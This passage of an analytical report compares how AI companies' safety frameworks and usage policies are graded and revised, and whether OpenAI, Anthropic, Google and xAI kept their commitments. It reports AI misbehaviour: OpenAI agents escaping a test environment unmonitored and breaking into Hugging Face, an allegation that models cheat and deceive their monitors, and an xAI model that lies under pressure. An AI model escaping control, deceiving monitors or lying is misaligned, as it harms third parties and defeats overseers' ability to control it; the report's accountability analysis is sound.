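Both marks are reasonable, because Amazon wrote more about its technical defences and Anthropic had disclosed more of the practices that the White House asked for. The first grading is more informative about the risk from a dishonest employee, and the second about how much an outside auditor could check. Neither team tried to steal model weights or inspected a company's systems, so the marks don't measure how hard such a theft would be.

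Google DeepMind's governance marks differ in a similar way. The Future of Life Institute gives it a C-, above Meta and xAI, while Stelling and colleagues place it below both. They deducted marks because its framework refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them. A grader who accepts evidence from outside the framework can give credit for bodies that the framework does not name.

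### Looking at what a framework demands

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins et al., 2025) uses affordance analysis instead of percentages. Affordance analysis studies what an object makes people do or lets them do. Applied to a policy, it separates what the text demands from what it only requests, encourages or allows, and from what it refuses.

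They concluded that OpenAI's framework does not guarantee any risk mitigation. They found that it requests evaluation of a small minority of AI risks and demands evaluation of none, and that it encourages the release of models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm. They also found that it allows the chief executive to decide alone to release more dangerous models, especially if other companies have done so, and only requests that the board's safety committee hold the chief executive to account.

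This conclusion is harsher than the framework's wording alone supports, because OpenAI's duties at the High and Critical levels are demands in any ordinary sense. It is more convincing as a claim about enforcement. Coggins and colleagues call the framework "materially nothing more than a PDF file", and OpenAI does judge for itself whether it has met those demands. One of the paper's examples is also weaker than it looks, because OpenAI released o1 with a Medium rating for persuasion in 2024, before the 2025 version of the framework, which no longer tracks persuasion.

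The same framework ranked second of twelve in the grading by Stelling and colleagues. The two results are compatible, because a framework can cover more subjects than its rivals and still leave the important decisions to the company. An analysis of this kind is better than a total score for finding such decisions, but it does not show which of two weak frameworks is better.

### Whether demanding criteria are fair

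Stelling and colleagues chose criteria that no company was expected to meet in full. One was a numerical limit on how often users could get around a model's safeguards, and no company scored above 10 percent on it. A criterion that everyone fails equally lowers every total without changing the ranking. Anthropic's overall score of 34 percent is therefore a better measure of how far the industry is from the ideal than of Anthropic's own performance.

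To show that higher scores were possible, the researchers combined the best mark any company received on each criterion. The total was 54 percent, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the best marks came to 75 percent and the median was 20 percent. The researchers infer that companies could adopt many established practices from older industries but have not. In risk analysis, the best marks came to only 39 percent, perhaps because nobody has yet developed good methods.

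The 54 percent figure shows what companies have been willing to promise, but it does not show that one company could carry out all those promises at once. Smaller or less advanced companies had the highest mark on 16 of the 65 criteria, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that such companies may face less pressure to do what they have written.

Other criteria affect some companies more than others. The governance criteria include a management risk committee, an executive risk officer and internal audit, all common in banking. A large company may already have these functions but score zero because its AI framework does not mention them. Weight security is a poor fit for Meta, which released its main models for download at the time. Meta scored 0 percent in the White House grading and 10 percent for its framework. Protection still matters before a release, but theft does less harm if the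 company plans to give the weights away. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring commitments to each company's role for reasons like this.

Rewarding firm language creates a similar problem, because a company that admits it does not yet know which safeguards will work can score lower than one that promises freely. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may suit a document meant to help a company learn. But if the purpose is accountability, firm wording deserves the higher mark because a breach is easier to prove.

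### The graders' own interests

SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and then graded it. G42 came third overall with 24 percent, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, and second in governance. Three of the graders also belonged to the group that had earlier proposed the criteria. SaferAI's advice may have improved G42's framework or only brought it closer to what SaferAI rewards, and readers cannot tell which from the score. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's connection to G42 and publish their reasoning, so readers can check each of G42's marks.

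The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. It campaigns for stricter control of AI, and bad grades help its case. An outside panel reduces the risk of bias but does not remove it, because the institute still runs the project. Companies also have an interest in looking good when they answer its survey, and they can describe practices that outsiders cannot check.

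None of this makes the marks wrong, and people with no connection to the field would struggle to grade these documents. A better safeguard would be to have several independent teams grade the same documents with one rubric. Alaga and colleagues suggest that a survey use more than 20 graders if possible, but note that few people have the expertise.

### Why a good mark says little about conduct

xAI received 75 percent, the joint highest mark, for its promise to publish information about risks. In July 2025 it had released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework at the time committed it to sharing evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues mention this case themselves. They graded the promise as written, and a grading of texts has no place to record that a company did something else.

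The graders' scale can mislead readers because it describes a score of 100 percent as "exemplary" implementation, when the graders had only read about the measures. Semafor told its readers that a score of 100 percent meant a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary way. The graders also did not judge whether a promised process was any good. A company could earn marks for defining a capability threshold even if it set the threshold so high that a dangerous model would never reach it.

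The White House grading comes closer to measuring what companies do, but it relies on what they publish about themselves. Wang and colleagues gave credit for positive steps and did not subtract points for steps in the other direction. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though they note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A low mark is also weak evidence of poor conduct, since a company may have good security and keep the details private.

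The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) uses more kinds of evidence. Reviewers for the winter edition described a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their practices. But an index grade averages results across very different subjects, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that it does not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

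Scores also go out of date when companies revise their documents. Anthropic's 34 percent is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. That version still contained the pause commitment that helped it earn one of the four top scores for halting development.

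## How the documents are revised

A grade applies to one version of a document, and companies revise their documents often. They usually describe the changes as clarifications. Many are, but a revision can also drop a ban or weaken a promise, and the company's summary may not mention it. Readers can find such changes by comparing two dated versions of the document.

### How to compare two versions

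A reader comparing two versions of a document needs the complete text of each and the dates they took effect. It is best to match the rules by subject, because companies often reorder them. If a rule is missing, the reader should check whether it has moved to another document. Reading the company's own summary of the changes last helps the reader see what it leaves out.

A change can make a rule stricter, looser, clearer or wider in scope, and some changes do more than one of these. For example, OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy prohibited automating "high-stakes decisions" in 13 listed areas without human review. The November 2026 text refers to "high-stakes actions", which include transactions and submissions, and gives the areas only as examples. OpenAI calls this a clarification, but it also widened the rule, which now clearly covers software that files documents with a court. Under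 the old wording, such software arguably made no decision.

Websites that track policies automatically are useful for finding old texts, but counting their entries would overstate how often the rules change. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Usage Policies* (2026) records a change on May 23, 2026, that affected only the language menu. The same tracker's change record for Anthropic (ConductAtlas, 2026) includes the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk, which did not change the text of Anthropic's policy.

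Trackers can also get the content wrong. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI · Usage Policies* prints a clause about access to Anthropic's Claude as if OpenAI had written it. ConductAtlas labels parts of its page about Anthropic's November 2026 policy as machine-written. That page reports that the sanctions "now include warnings and throttling", but the old wording it quotes already included throttling.

A policy can change without a new effective date, so a customer who checks only the date can miss the revision. Anthropic's website holds two archived usage policies that both give June 6, 2024, as their effective date. They are almost identical, but only one reserves Anthropic's right to agree different restrictions with certain government customers. Neither copy shows which came first. Anthropic probably added the clause later, because its *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced contractual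 exceptions for selected agencies, and an aggregator's summary, Best of AI's *Expanding Access to Claude for Government* (2024), dates that announcement to June 26.

A separate help page, Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), now covers these government contracts and is dated separately. A reader who compares only the policies could therefore miss a change to the exceptions.

The date in a changelog can also be either the day a change was published or the day it took effect. OpenAI's entry for October 29, 2025, uses the effective date, since a copy of the policy printed on October 3 already contains the entry. The entry for October 21, 2026, uses the publication date, and those changes took effect on November 20.

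### OpenAI's usage policy since 2021

OpenAI's changelog has 14 entries, from February 26, 2021, to October 21, 2026. Nine of them date from 2021 and 2022, when OpenAI was still working out which applications to approve. In the first, OpenAI clarified that it did not allow generators of tweets and Instagram posts. In March 2021 it added detailed requirements for judging applications case by case, and a year later it reorganized the rules around a process called App Review.

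In late 2022, OpenAI stopped reviewing developers' apps before launch. From October 25, developers who had submitted an app no longer had to wait for approval, as long as they complied with the policies. On November 9, OpenAI also stopped requiring developers to register their apps and said it would instead look for violations through automated and manual monitoring.

OpenAI's next revisions mostly merged existing rules. It combined its separate policies on applications and content in February 2023, and adopted a single policy for all its products and services in October 2025.

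The 2026 revision brought back an approval requirement for firms that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. The October 2025 policy already required approval for national security and intelligence work, and the revision added law enforcement.

Only the two entries from late 2022 in OpenAI's changelog openly describe a rule becoming looser, and no entry mentions the removal of a prohibition, though OpenAI has removed some. In February 2023, OpenAI prohibited "adult content, adult industries, and dating apps" and required chatbots to disclose that they were AI. Neither rule appears in the October 2025 policy, and none of the three changelog entries from that period mentions either rule.

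OpenAI also changed its description of penalties. The 2023 policy said that OpenAI might ask a customer to make changes, and that repeated or serious violations could lead to suspension or termination. By October 2025, the policy said only that violators might lose access or face other penalties. It no longer suggested that OpenAI treats repeat violations more severely than first ones, though OpenAI may still do so.

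The 2026 entry does not mention the new wording of the rule on licensed advice. This omission is less suspicious than others, because the change mostly favours ordinary users and OpenAI had little reason to hide it.

A rule that is new to a usage policy may also have existed earlier in another document. OpenAI describes the long new section on training other models in its usage policy as a clarification of "existing restrictions". The October 2025 policy contains no such restrictions, so the basic ban must have been in another document, presumably the terms of service.

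### The military ban that disappeared in January 2024

According to the changelog, OpenAI revised its policy on January 10, 2024, "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". In *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"*, Biddle (2024) reported for The Intercept that the revision also removed an explicit ban on military use. The old policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, giving "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new policy still prohibited developing or using weapons but no longer mentioned the military.

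OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix defended the revision in EEDesignIt's *OpenAI Changes ‘Military and Warfare’ Usage Ban Wording*. He said the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, because everyday users around the world could now build their own versions of ChatGPT.

That explains why OpenAI shortened the text, but the changelog entry is still misleading. A ban on "military and warfare" could cover uses that a general rule against harming others does not. An army that used ChatGPT to plan the delivery of spare parts might have broken the old rule, read literally, without using the model to harm anyone directly. The revision therefore made the policy looser as well as shorter. By October 2025 OpenAI had taken a middle position, requiring its approval for national security uses.

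An incomplete copy of a policy can hide a deletion. A repost of the February 2023 policy includes the heading "Activity that has high risk of physical harm" but omits the examples beneath it, which included the military ban. A reader who compared the repost with the 2024 text would not have seen that the ban had been removed.

In October 2025, viral posts claimed that OpenAI had just banned ChatGPT from giving medical and legal advice. OpenAI executives replied that the model's behaviour had not changed, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says ChatGPT's Health and Legal Responses Are Unchanged After Policy Rewrite*. The American law firm Baker Donelson also told organizations in an alert, *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, that users could still ask such questions. OpenAI's 2023 policy, by then more than two years old, already prohibited tailored legal advice unless a qualified person reviewed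 it.

### Four versions of Anthropic's usage policy

Anthropic's policy has become much longer and more specific since 2023, but it has not moved steadily in one direction.

| | September 2023 | June 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political campaigning | Forbidden to businesses | Forbidden to everyone | Allowed unless it is deceptive, disrupts democratic processes or targets voters | Allowed unless it is deceptive or disruptive |
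| Who must follow the high-risk rules | Businesses giving consumers legal, medical or financial advice | Businesses in seven areas, for advice to the public or decisions about individuals | Businesses with consumer-facing uses | Anyone who uses Claude for recommendations in 11 areas or to control dangerous machines |
| When Anthropic may act | If it "discovers" a violation | If it "learns" of one | If it "learns" of one | If it "suspects" one |
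| Sanctions named | Warning, changed safety settings, suspension | Slower access, suspension, termination | The same as in 2024 | Warning, slower or limited access, suspension, termination |

The 2024 revision extended several rules for businesses to all users. It also loosened some rules. In September 2023, Anthropic had prohibited businesses from making automated decisions about who could get a loan, a job or a home. The 2024 text instead listed such decisions as high-risk uses and allowed them if a qualified professional reviewed them. This change is smaller if the old ban on "automated" decisions never covered decisions that a person checked. Anthropic also dropped a ban on sports betting. Its *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) mentions neither change and describes the high-risk rules only as added requirements.

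Anthropic was more open about the main change in 2025. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) acknowledges that the ban on campaigning and lobbying had been broad, and that users had complained it hindered policy research, civic education and political writing, so Anthropic narrowed it. The November 2026 policy goes a little further by no longer naming voter targeting in its section on democratic processes.

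The same announcement describes another change less accurately, as "clarifying" that the high-risk requirements applied to consumer-facing outputs and not to dealings between businesses. The 2024 policy had expressly included decisions about an individual, even if no consumer saw the output. Under that policy, an employer that used Claude internally to screen job applicants had to have a professional review the results. Under the 2025 wording, the employer could argue that the rule no longer applied. The November 2026 policy removes that argument because it names candidate screening and is not limited to consumer-facing uses.

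Anthropic's 2025 summary also left out a change that would have made the company look stricter. BrainAI Pro's *Anthropic tightens Claude usage policy, bans CBRN and high‑yield explosive assistance* (2025) reports that the new text explicitly banned help with biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2024 policy already contained a general ban on designing weapons, so the new rule mainly made the ban clearer. Anthropic said its list covered only "some of the changes". Leaving a change out of a summary therefore does not prove that a company wanted to hide it.

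Anthropic's 2026 revision of its usage policy tightened some rules and loosened others. The 2024 policy prohibited customers from using its models to make criminal justice decisions, such as those on parole and sentencing. The current policy also prohibits using the models to suggest such decisions, and it names decisions to investigate or arrest. However, Anthropic now prohibits rating people's trustworthiness only when this is done without notification or consent, whereas the 2024 policy prohibited it entirely. Anthropic also removed the automatic publication of journalism from its list of high-risk uses.

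### One sentence compared in full

The sentence on sanctions is short, but it determines what Anthropic may do to a customer and on what evidence.

In 2024, the enforcement sentence in Anthropic's Usage Policy began "If we learn that you have violated our Usage Policy" and allowed Anthropic to throttle, suspend or terminate access. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* quotes the same wording from the version before the current one. The November 2026 sentence begins "If we suspect that you may have violated our Usage Policy" and adds warning the customer and limiting access to the possible responses.

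The first half of the sentence became stricter for customers. The old wording required Anthropic to learn of a violation, which is possible only if there was one. If Anthropic banned a pharmacology student because a filter mistook her coursework for an attempt to make a poison, she could argue under that wording that there was no violation to learn of, so Anthropic had no grounds for the ban under its own policy. Under the new wording, an honest suspicion is enough, even if mistaken. The words "may have" reduce the requirement further, because Anthropic needs only to suspect that a violation is possible.

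The second half became milder in 2026, at least on paper, because Anthropic can now respond with a warning or a partial limit. The 2023 policy had also allowed Anthropic to issue a warning and ask for a change in behaviour, but the 2024 revision removed warnings from the list.

The new sentence allows Anthropic to act on suspicion and to impose milder sanctions such as warnings, but it doesn't link the two. Anthropic may therefore terminate an account on suspicion without a warning, or respond to a proven violation with only a warning. If suspicion justified only a warning, the new sentence would be fairer than the old one, since customers could correct a mistake before losing access.

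The new wording may disclose Anthropic's existing practice rather than change it. Automated systems detect likely violations, and a company that waited for certainty would often act too late. Only figures on bans and successful appeals from before and after November 2026 could show whether Anthropic treats customers differently under the new wording.

### How the safety frameworks changed

Customers usually get about a month's notice of a new usage policy. Anthropic announced its 2024 changes 27 days before they took effect and its 2025 changes 31 days before, and OpenAI gave 30 days' notice in 2026. Safety frameworks can change without notice. Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026, the day it took effect. The difference makes sense in contract terms, because a framework restricts only the company, but a same-day change gives outsiders no time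 to object before the company drops a commitment.

Anthropic lists four versions of its policy before 3.0: 1.0 in September 2023, 2.0 in October 2024, 2.1 in March 2025 and 2.2 in May 2025. By July 8, 2026, less than five months after 3.0, the policy had reached version 3.4. The early versions set out groups of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely open, intending to define them once it better understood more capable models.

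Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest case of a company lowering a requirement shortly before having to meet it. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic changed its level 3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied level 3. Anthropic argued that such insiders add little to the risks the standard addresses. That may be right, and companies often learn what a standard requires only when they try to meet it. But Anthropic could have reasoned the same way in 2023, when it made the promise and did not yet have a model to which level 3 applied.

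#### A threshold that moved within weeks

Versions 3.0 and 3.1 are 37 days apart. Some of the changes are trivial, such as adding a missing word to the phrase "moved forward training". Another is important because it changes when a model counts as "highly capable", and Anthropic's duties to delay apply only to such models.

Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold for automated research if it could achieve in one year what took two years at the 2018 to 2024 pace of progress. In version 3.1, Anthropic replaced this test with the two still in use, one for replacing its whole research staff and one for doubling the pace of AI progress.

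The new wording is clearer, but it is stricter only in some cases. It can apply to a model that replaces every researcher without doubling the pace of progress, which the old test would not have covered. But the old test was based on what a model could do, while the new speed test requires Anthropic to observe or expect an actual doubling. The baseline also changed, from the pace of 2018 to 2024 to the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. If larger computers alone had made progress 50 percent faster than in those years, the new test would require three times the 2018 to 2024 pace (1.5 × 2), where the old one required twice.

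Anthropic qualified the speed test in July 2026. Each of these edits is defensible, but because of them, anyone checking whether Anthropic has kept a promise about highly capable models must first find out which definition was in force at the time.

#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it with version 2 in April 2025. Version 2 is clearer about the evidence OpenAI needs for its safeguards. It is also narrower, because it no longer tracks persuasion, and looser, because it lets OpenAI adjust its requirements in response to competitors' conduct.

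OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework in August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach. It has already tightened its practice but has not yet published the new text. When it does, the most important clauses to compare with the current version will be that allowance and the duty to halt at Critical. It will also matter whether the new rules on monitoring during training have become part of the framework or remain in blog posts.

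Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and issued new versions in February and September 2025. The September version added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers. OpenAI had revised its framework in the opposite direction five months earlier, when it stopped tracking persuasion, although the two companies were looking at much the same evidence.

### The end of Anthropic's pause commitment

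Version 3.0 removed Anthropic's commitment to pause if its protections were not ready in time. In its announcement, Anthropic gave three main reasons:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Anthropic found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But the tests do not establish that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models appear before such studies finish.
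- **Politics.** Anthropic had hoped that dangerous capabilities would persuade governments to act. Instead, policy shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and discussions of safety made little headway at the federal level in the United States.
- **Requirements beyond one company.** Some of the protections for more capable models might be impossible without help from others. As an example, Anthropic cites RAND, which judged its own highest level of security "currently not possible".

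Anthropic's main complaint is that ambiguous results were too weak to persuade other companies and governments. Uncertainty about whether a model had crossed a threshold explains less of the revision, because Anthropic had responded to it by applying the stricter safeguards as a precaution and could have continued to do so.

The impossibility of some safeguards is not a complete reason either. Anthropic had promised to put the protections in place or stop, and it could have stopped without anyone's help, though doing so might have been ruinous.

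On competition, Anthropic argued that if one company paused alone, less careful companies would set the pace. It said this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Critics reply that companies promised to pause when they were unlikely to have to, and withdrew the promise when keeping it became a burden. The criticism extends beyond Anthropic, because the AI Safety Index reviewers found weakened or abandoned pause commitments at three other companies.

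Anthropic's account partly supports the charge. The company writes that it recognized from the beginning that one company would probably be unable to provide some of the later safeguards, and that it hoped to coordinate with governments by then. It had therefore foreseen the difficulty, but that coordination did not happen and the deadline came closer. The duties to delay that remain in the policy also support the charge. They apply if Anthropic is clearly ahead or if all its competitors at the same level are careful, when a delay would disadvantage it least.

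In Anthropic's favor, the old policy did make it spend money and effort. To meet the level 3 standard, it built classifiers, filters that detect and block dangerous requests and answers, and it has kept improving them since May 2025. It also withdrew the pause commitment openly, so readers could see what they were losing, unlike readers of OpenAI's changelog in January 2024. Anthropic could have kept the commitment on paper by defining levels 4 and 5 so that they were easy to meet, but it rejected that option because it would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy.

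On balance, the critics are right that Anthropic dropped the promise because of the disadvantages of keeping it, though the main disadvantage Anthropic cites is falling behind less careful companies. If a pause by one company would make a catastrophe more likely, keeping the promise would have been a mistake. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in September 2023, when it made the promise. Governments and other companies then had some reason to rely on the commitment, which lasted 29 months without requiring Anthropic to pause. That history is relevant to how far the next voluntary promise can be trusted.

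### Would shared standards hold better?

Anthropic expected its first policy to influence other companies and hoped for a "race to the top", in which they would copy and improve on each other's safeguards until their policies became voluntary industry standards or shaped the law. This partly worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union drew on the same ideas. But each company kept control of its own framework and could weaken it as easily as it had strengthened it.

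By the end of 2026, OpenAI had reached much the same view of the problem. Around December 1 it proposed common standards, under which a careful company would no longer fall behind its competitors when it stopped to improve its safeguards. This would address the strongest reason companies give for weakening their promises.

A shared standard would also change who can revise the rules, but only if someone other than the companies controls the text. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is more specific about this than OpenAI's proposal. It recommends that third parties decide which companies must make a case for the safety of their models and whether each case is good enough. Under national regulation, countries should harmonize their rules, and in the meantime standards bodies or auditors could do some of the work voluntarily. Since OpenAI's proposal names no enforcer, a company could leave the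 shared standard as Anthropic left its pause commitment, by publishing a new version and explaining why.

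## Whether companies kept to their own frameworks

A company that rewrites a promise before it falls due has not broken it, so a fair check compares what the company did with the text in force at the time. The possible verdicts are that the company kept the promise, broke it, rewrote it first, or acted in a way that outsiders cannot judge. Much of the evidence comes from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies. Gallagher sets out the group's main cases in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* and argues for stricter rules, so the companies' replies matter where the wording is disputed.

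| Promise | What the company did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| xAI: publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Published a draft on time and a fuller version in August | Broken |
| xAI: deploy no model that lies more than half the time on a set test (August 2025) | Released one that scored 71.9% a week later | Broken |
| Google: run new tests when a model's performance rises materially | Upgraded Gemini's Deep Think mode in February 2026 and pointed to older tests | Impossible to tell |
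| Anthropic: test models every three months (2023) | Finished one round three days late in 2024 | Broken, by a little |
| Anthropic: define safety level 4 before reaching level 3 (2023) | Changed the system of levels in 2024 and reached level 3 in 2025 | Rewritten first |
| Anthropic: report on sabotage risks for models well beyond Claude Opus 4.5 | Published a report for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 | Kept |
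| OpenAI: safeguards against misalignment at the High level (April 2025) | Released GPT-5.3-Codex, apparently without them, in February 2026 | Probably broken; OpenAI disputes it |

### Deadlines, cards and a limit on lying

xAI's draft framework of February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, and the more complete version came six months after the deadline set in Seoul. The missing model card for Grok 4, in July, broke the draft's own promise to share evaluation results. Both breaches are easy to establish because anyone can check whether a document exists and when it appeared.

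The August version contained an unusually exact rule: xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. The rule as Gallagher reports it has no exception for coding models, though one might have been sensible. Gallagher adds that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts on its own, as coding agents do. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 percent, one percentage point below the limit.

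It is harder to tell whether Google kept to its Frontier Safety Framework, in which it promises evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google released an upgraded version of Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer on each problem. It scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Asked again, Google said it had also "conducted additional safety evaluations". A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

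Google's first answer didn't address the promise, which depends on how much performance rises, not on whether the underlying model is new. The extra thinking time probably produced some of the 53-point gain, but a gain that large is material on any reading. The second answer, if true, would satisfy the promise. Outsiders had no results to check it against, and the promise that Gallagher quotes is to run evaluations, not to publish them immediately.

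### What Anthropic reported about itself

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and reported four lapses:

- It completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval had ended.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of autonomy without updating the policy, which the policy arguably required.
- Some evaluations lacked basic ways of drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
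- In one area, it had not designed the tests to provide the sixfold safety margin for further scaling that the policy called for.

The missing techniques matter more than the late tests, because a model tested without them can look weaker than it is and appear to be below a threshold it has crossed. Anthropic judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low, and concluded that all four lapses posed minimal risk. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked that judgement.

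Anthropic responded partly by relaxing the rules it had failed to follow. It doubled the interval between evaluations to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse, and revised the policy to acknowledge that it couldn't yet predict a safety margin with confidence. It also began tracking gaps in its testing methods. These corrections were reasonable for a new policy, but they also meant that the same conduct a year later would have broken fewer commitments.

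Revising a framework can remove a breach, as happened with Anthropic's promise about safety level 4. In September 2023 the company committed to define that level by the time it reached level 3. When it released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the definition was missing. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated" and cited the October 2024 revision, which had changed what the levels meant. The company later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for level 4. Obsolete replied that the policy still lacked the "warning sign evaluations" included in the original promise, which were tests that would show a model getting close to that level. Anthropic was correct about the text in force, but its main version history did not highlight the change, which readers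 could find only in a marked-up PDF linked from the same page.

Anthropic kept another promise that its policy did not require. The policy at the time called for a detailed case on misalignment once a model passed a threshold for automated research. Anthropic found it increasingly hard to confidently rule out that its models had passed it. So when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not that model had passed the threshold. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on February 10, 2026.

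Anthropic's record on outside review of its Risk Reports is hard to judge because the company has promised so little. Its policy requires a review only in a narrow case, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request one since April 29, 2026. Anthropic could publish most of its reports without outside review and still comply with its policy.

The most consequential decisions are about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, has described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding that they had those capabilities could have forced a ruinous slowdown. According to Gallagher, Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls under this pressure. Readers outside the company cannot independently confirm that its calls were reasonable.

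### GPT-5.3-Codex and an "ambiguous" rule

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes it as the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". Within days the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its Preparedness Framework and therefore SB 53, California's law on frontier models. At the High level, the framework requires safeguards against both malicious users and a misaligned model. The group argued that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards against a misaligned model in place.

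Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". In OpenAI's view, the additional safeguards are needed only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal unaided over a long time. OpenAI said it had clarified this in the safety report released with the model. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the original wording was not ambiguous.

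The critics have the better argument. The framework attaches the duty to the High level and does not mention autonomy as a further condition for cybersecurity. OpenAI could also have revised the framework beforehand, but it published its interpretation together with the model whose compliance depended on it. Gallagher notes that OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. On OpenAI's reading, the duty would therefore depend on a condition that nobody can test reliably, and OpenAI could always say it had not been met.

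OpenAI has two other possible defences. The first is its statement that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached High and was only taking a precaution. This is less convincing because OpenAI also announced that it was activating the safeguards that go with High. The second concerns the duty on misalignment, which also applies to large-scale use inside the company. The framework does not define "large-scale", so OpenAI could argue that its internal use did not qualify. But a software company's staff would probably use a coding model widely, so this defence would need facts that OpenAI has not published.

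A breach of the Preparedness Framework would not automatically be a breach of SB 53, because OpenAI has had a separate document for that law since May 2026. In February, though, the framework was the obvious candidate for the document the law required, so the Midas Project's legal claim is stronger than a similar claim about a later model would be. Only California's Attorney General can bring such a claim to court, and he has since sued OpenAI over something else.

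### The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

The attack shows a serious failure of control, but OpenAI has not publicly settled the details that determine whether it broke its framework. The model that escaped had probably reached High in cybersecurity, since OpenAI had already rated earlier models at that level. The framework calls for continuous monitoring at High, but does so in an illustrative appendix. Its safeguards against misalignment begin with large-scale internal use, and a test with hundreds of agents may or may not qualify.

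California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September. At the start of October, the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena for further information about cybersecurity incidents and risks. Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) mentions neither SB 53 nor GPT-5.3-Codex in its account of the suit.

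The suit still bears on OpenAI's promises, because Bonta calls the company's statements about safety and security deceptive. In *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, the Associated Press (2026) quotes his allegation that OpenAI actually developed models that cheat, deceive their monitors and attack third parties. The state can argue that the company's statements as a whole misled people, without having to show that OpenAI violated a particular clause of a framework. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack. No court has ruled on either claim.

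The state seeks up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 of these events as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe up to $400,000 together (80 × 2 × $2,500), although a court might count violations differently. The state also demands that OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost it far more.

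### The costly decisions of 2026

A framework's effect is clearest when it makes a company do something expensive that it would otherwise have avoided. OpenAI and Anthropic paused or delayed work several times in 2026, but the text of their frameworks clearly required few of these pauses or delays.

| Decision | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses part of its work on Astra, August 7 | Not yet, because it had not found that Astra had reached Critical |
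| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and holds back its largest run, August | Mostly not |
| OpenAI stops training its most capable models, September to October | Probably for any model at Critical |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, late September | Only if it found the safeguards insufficient |
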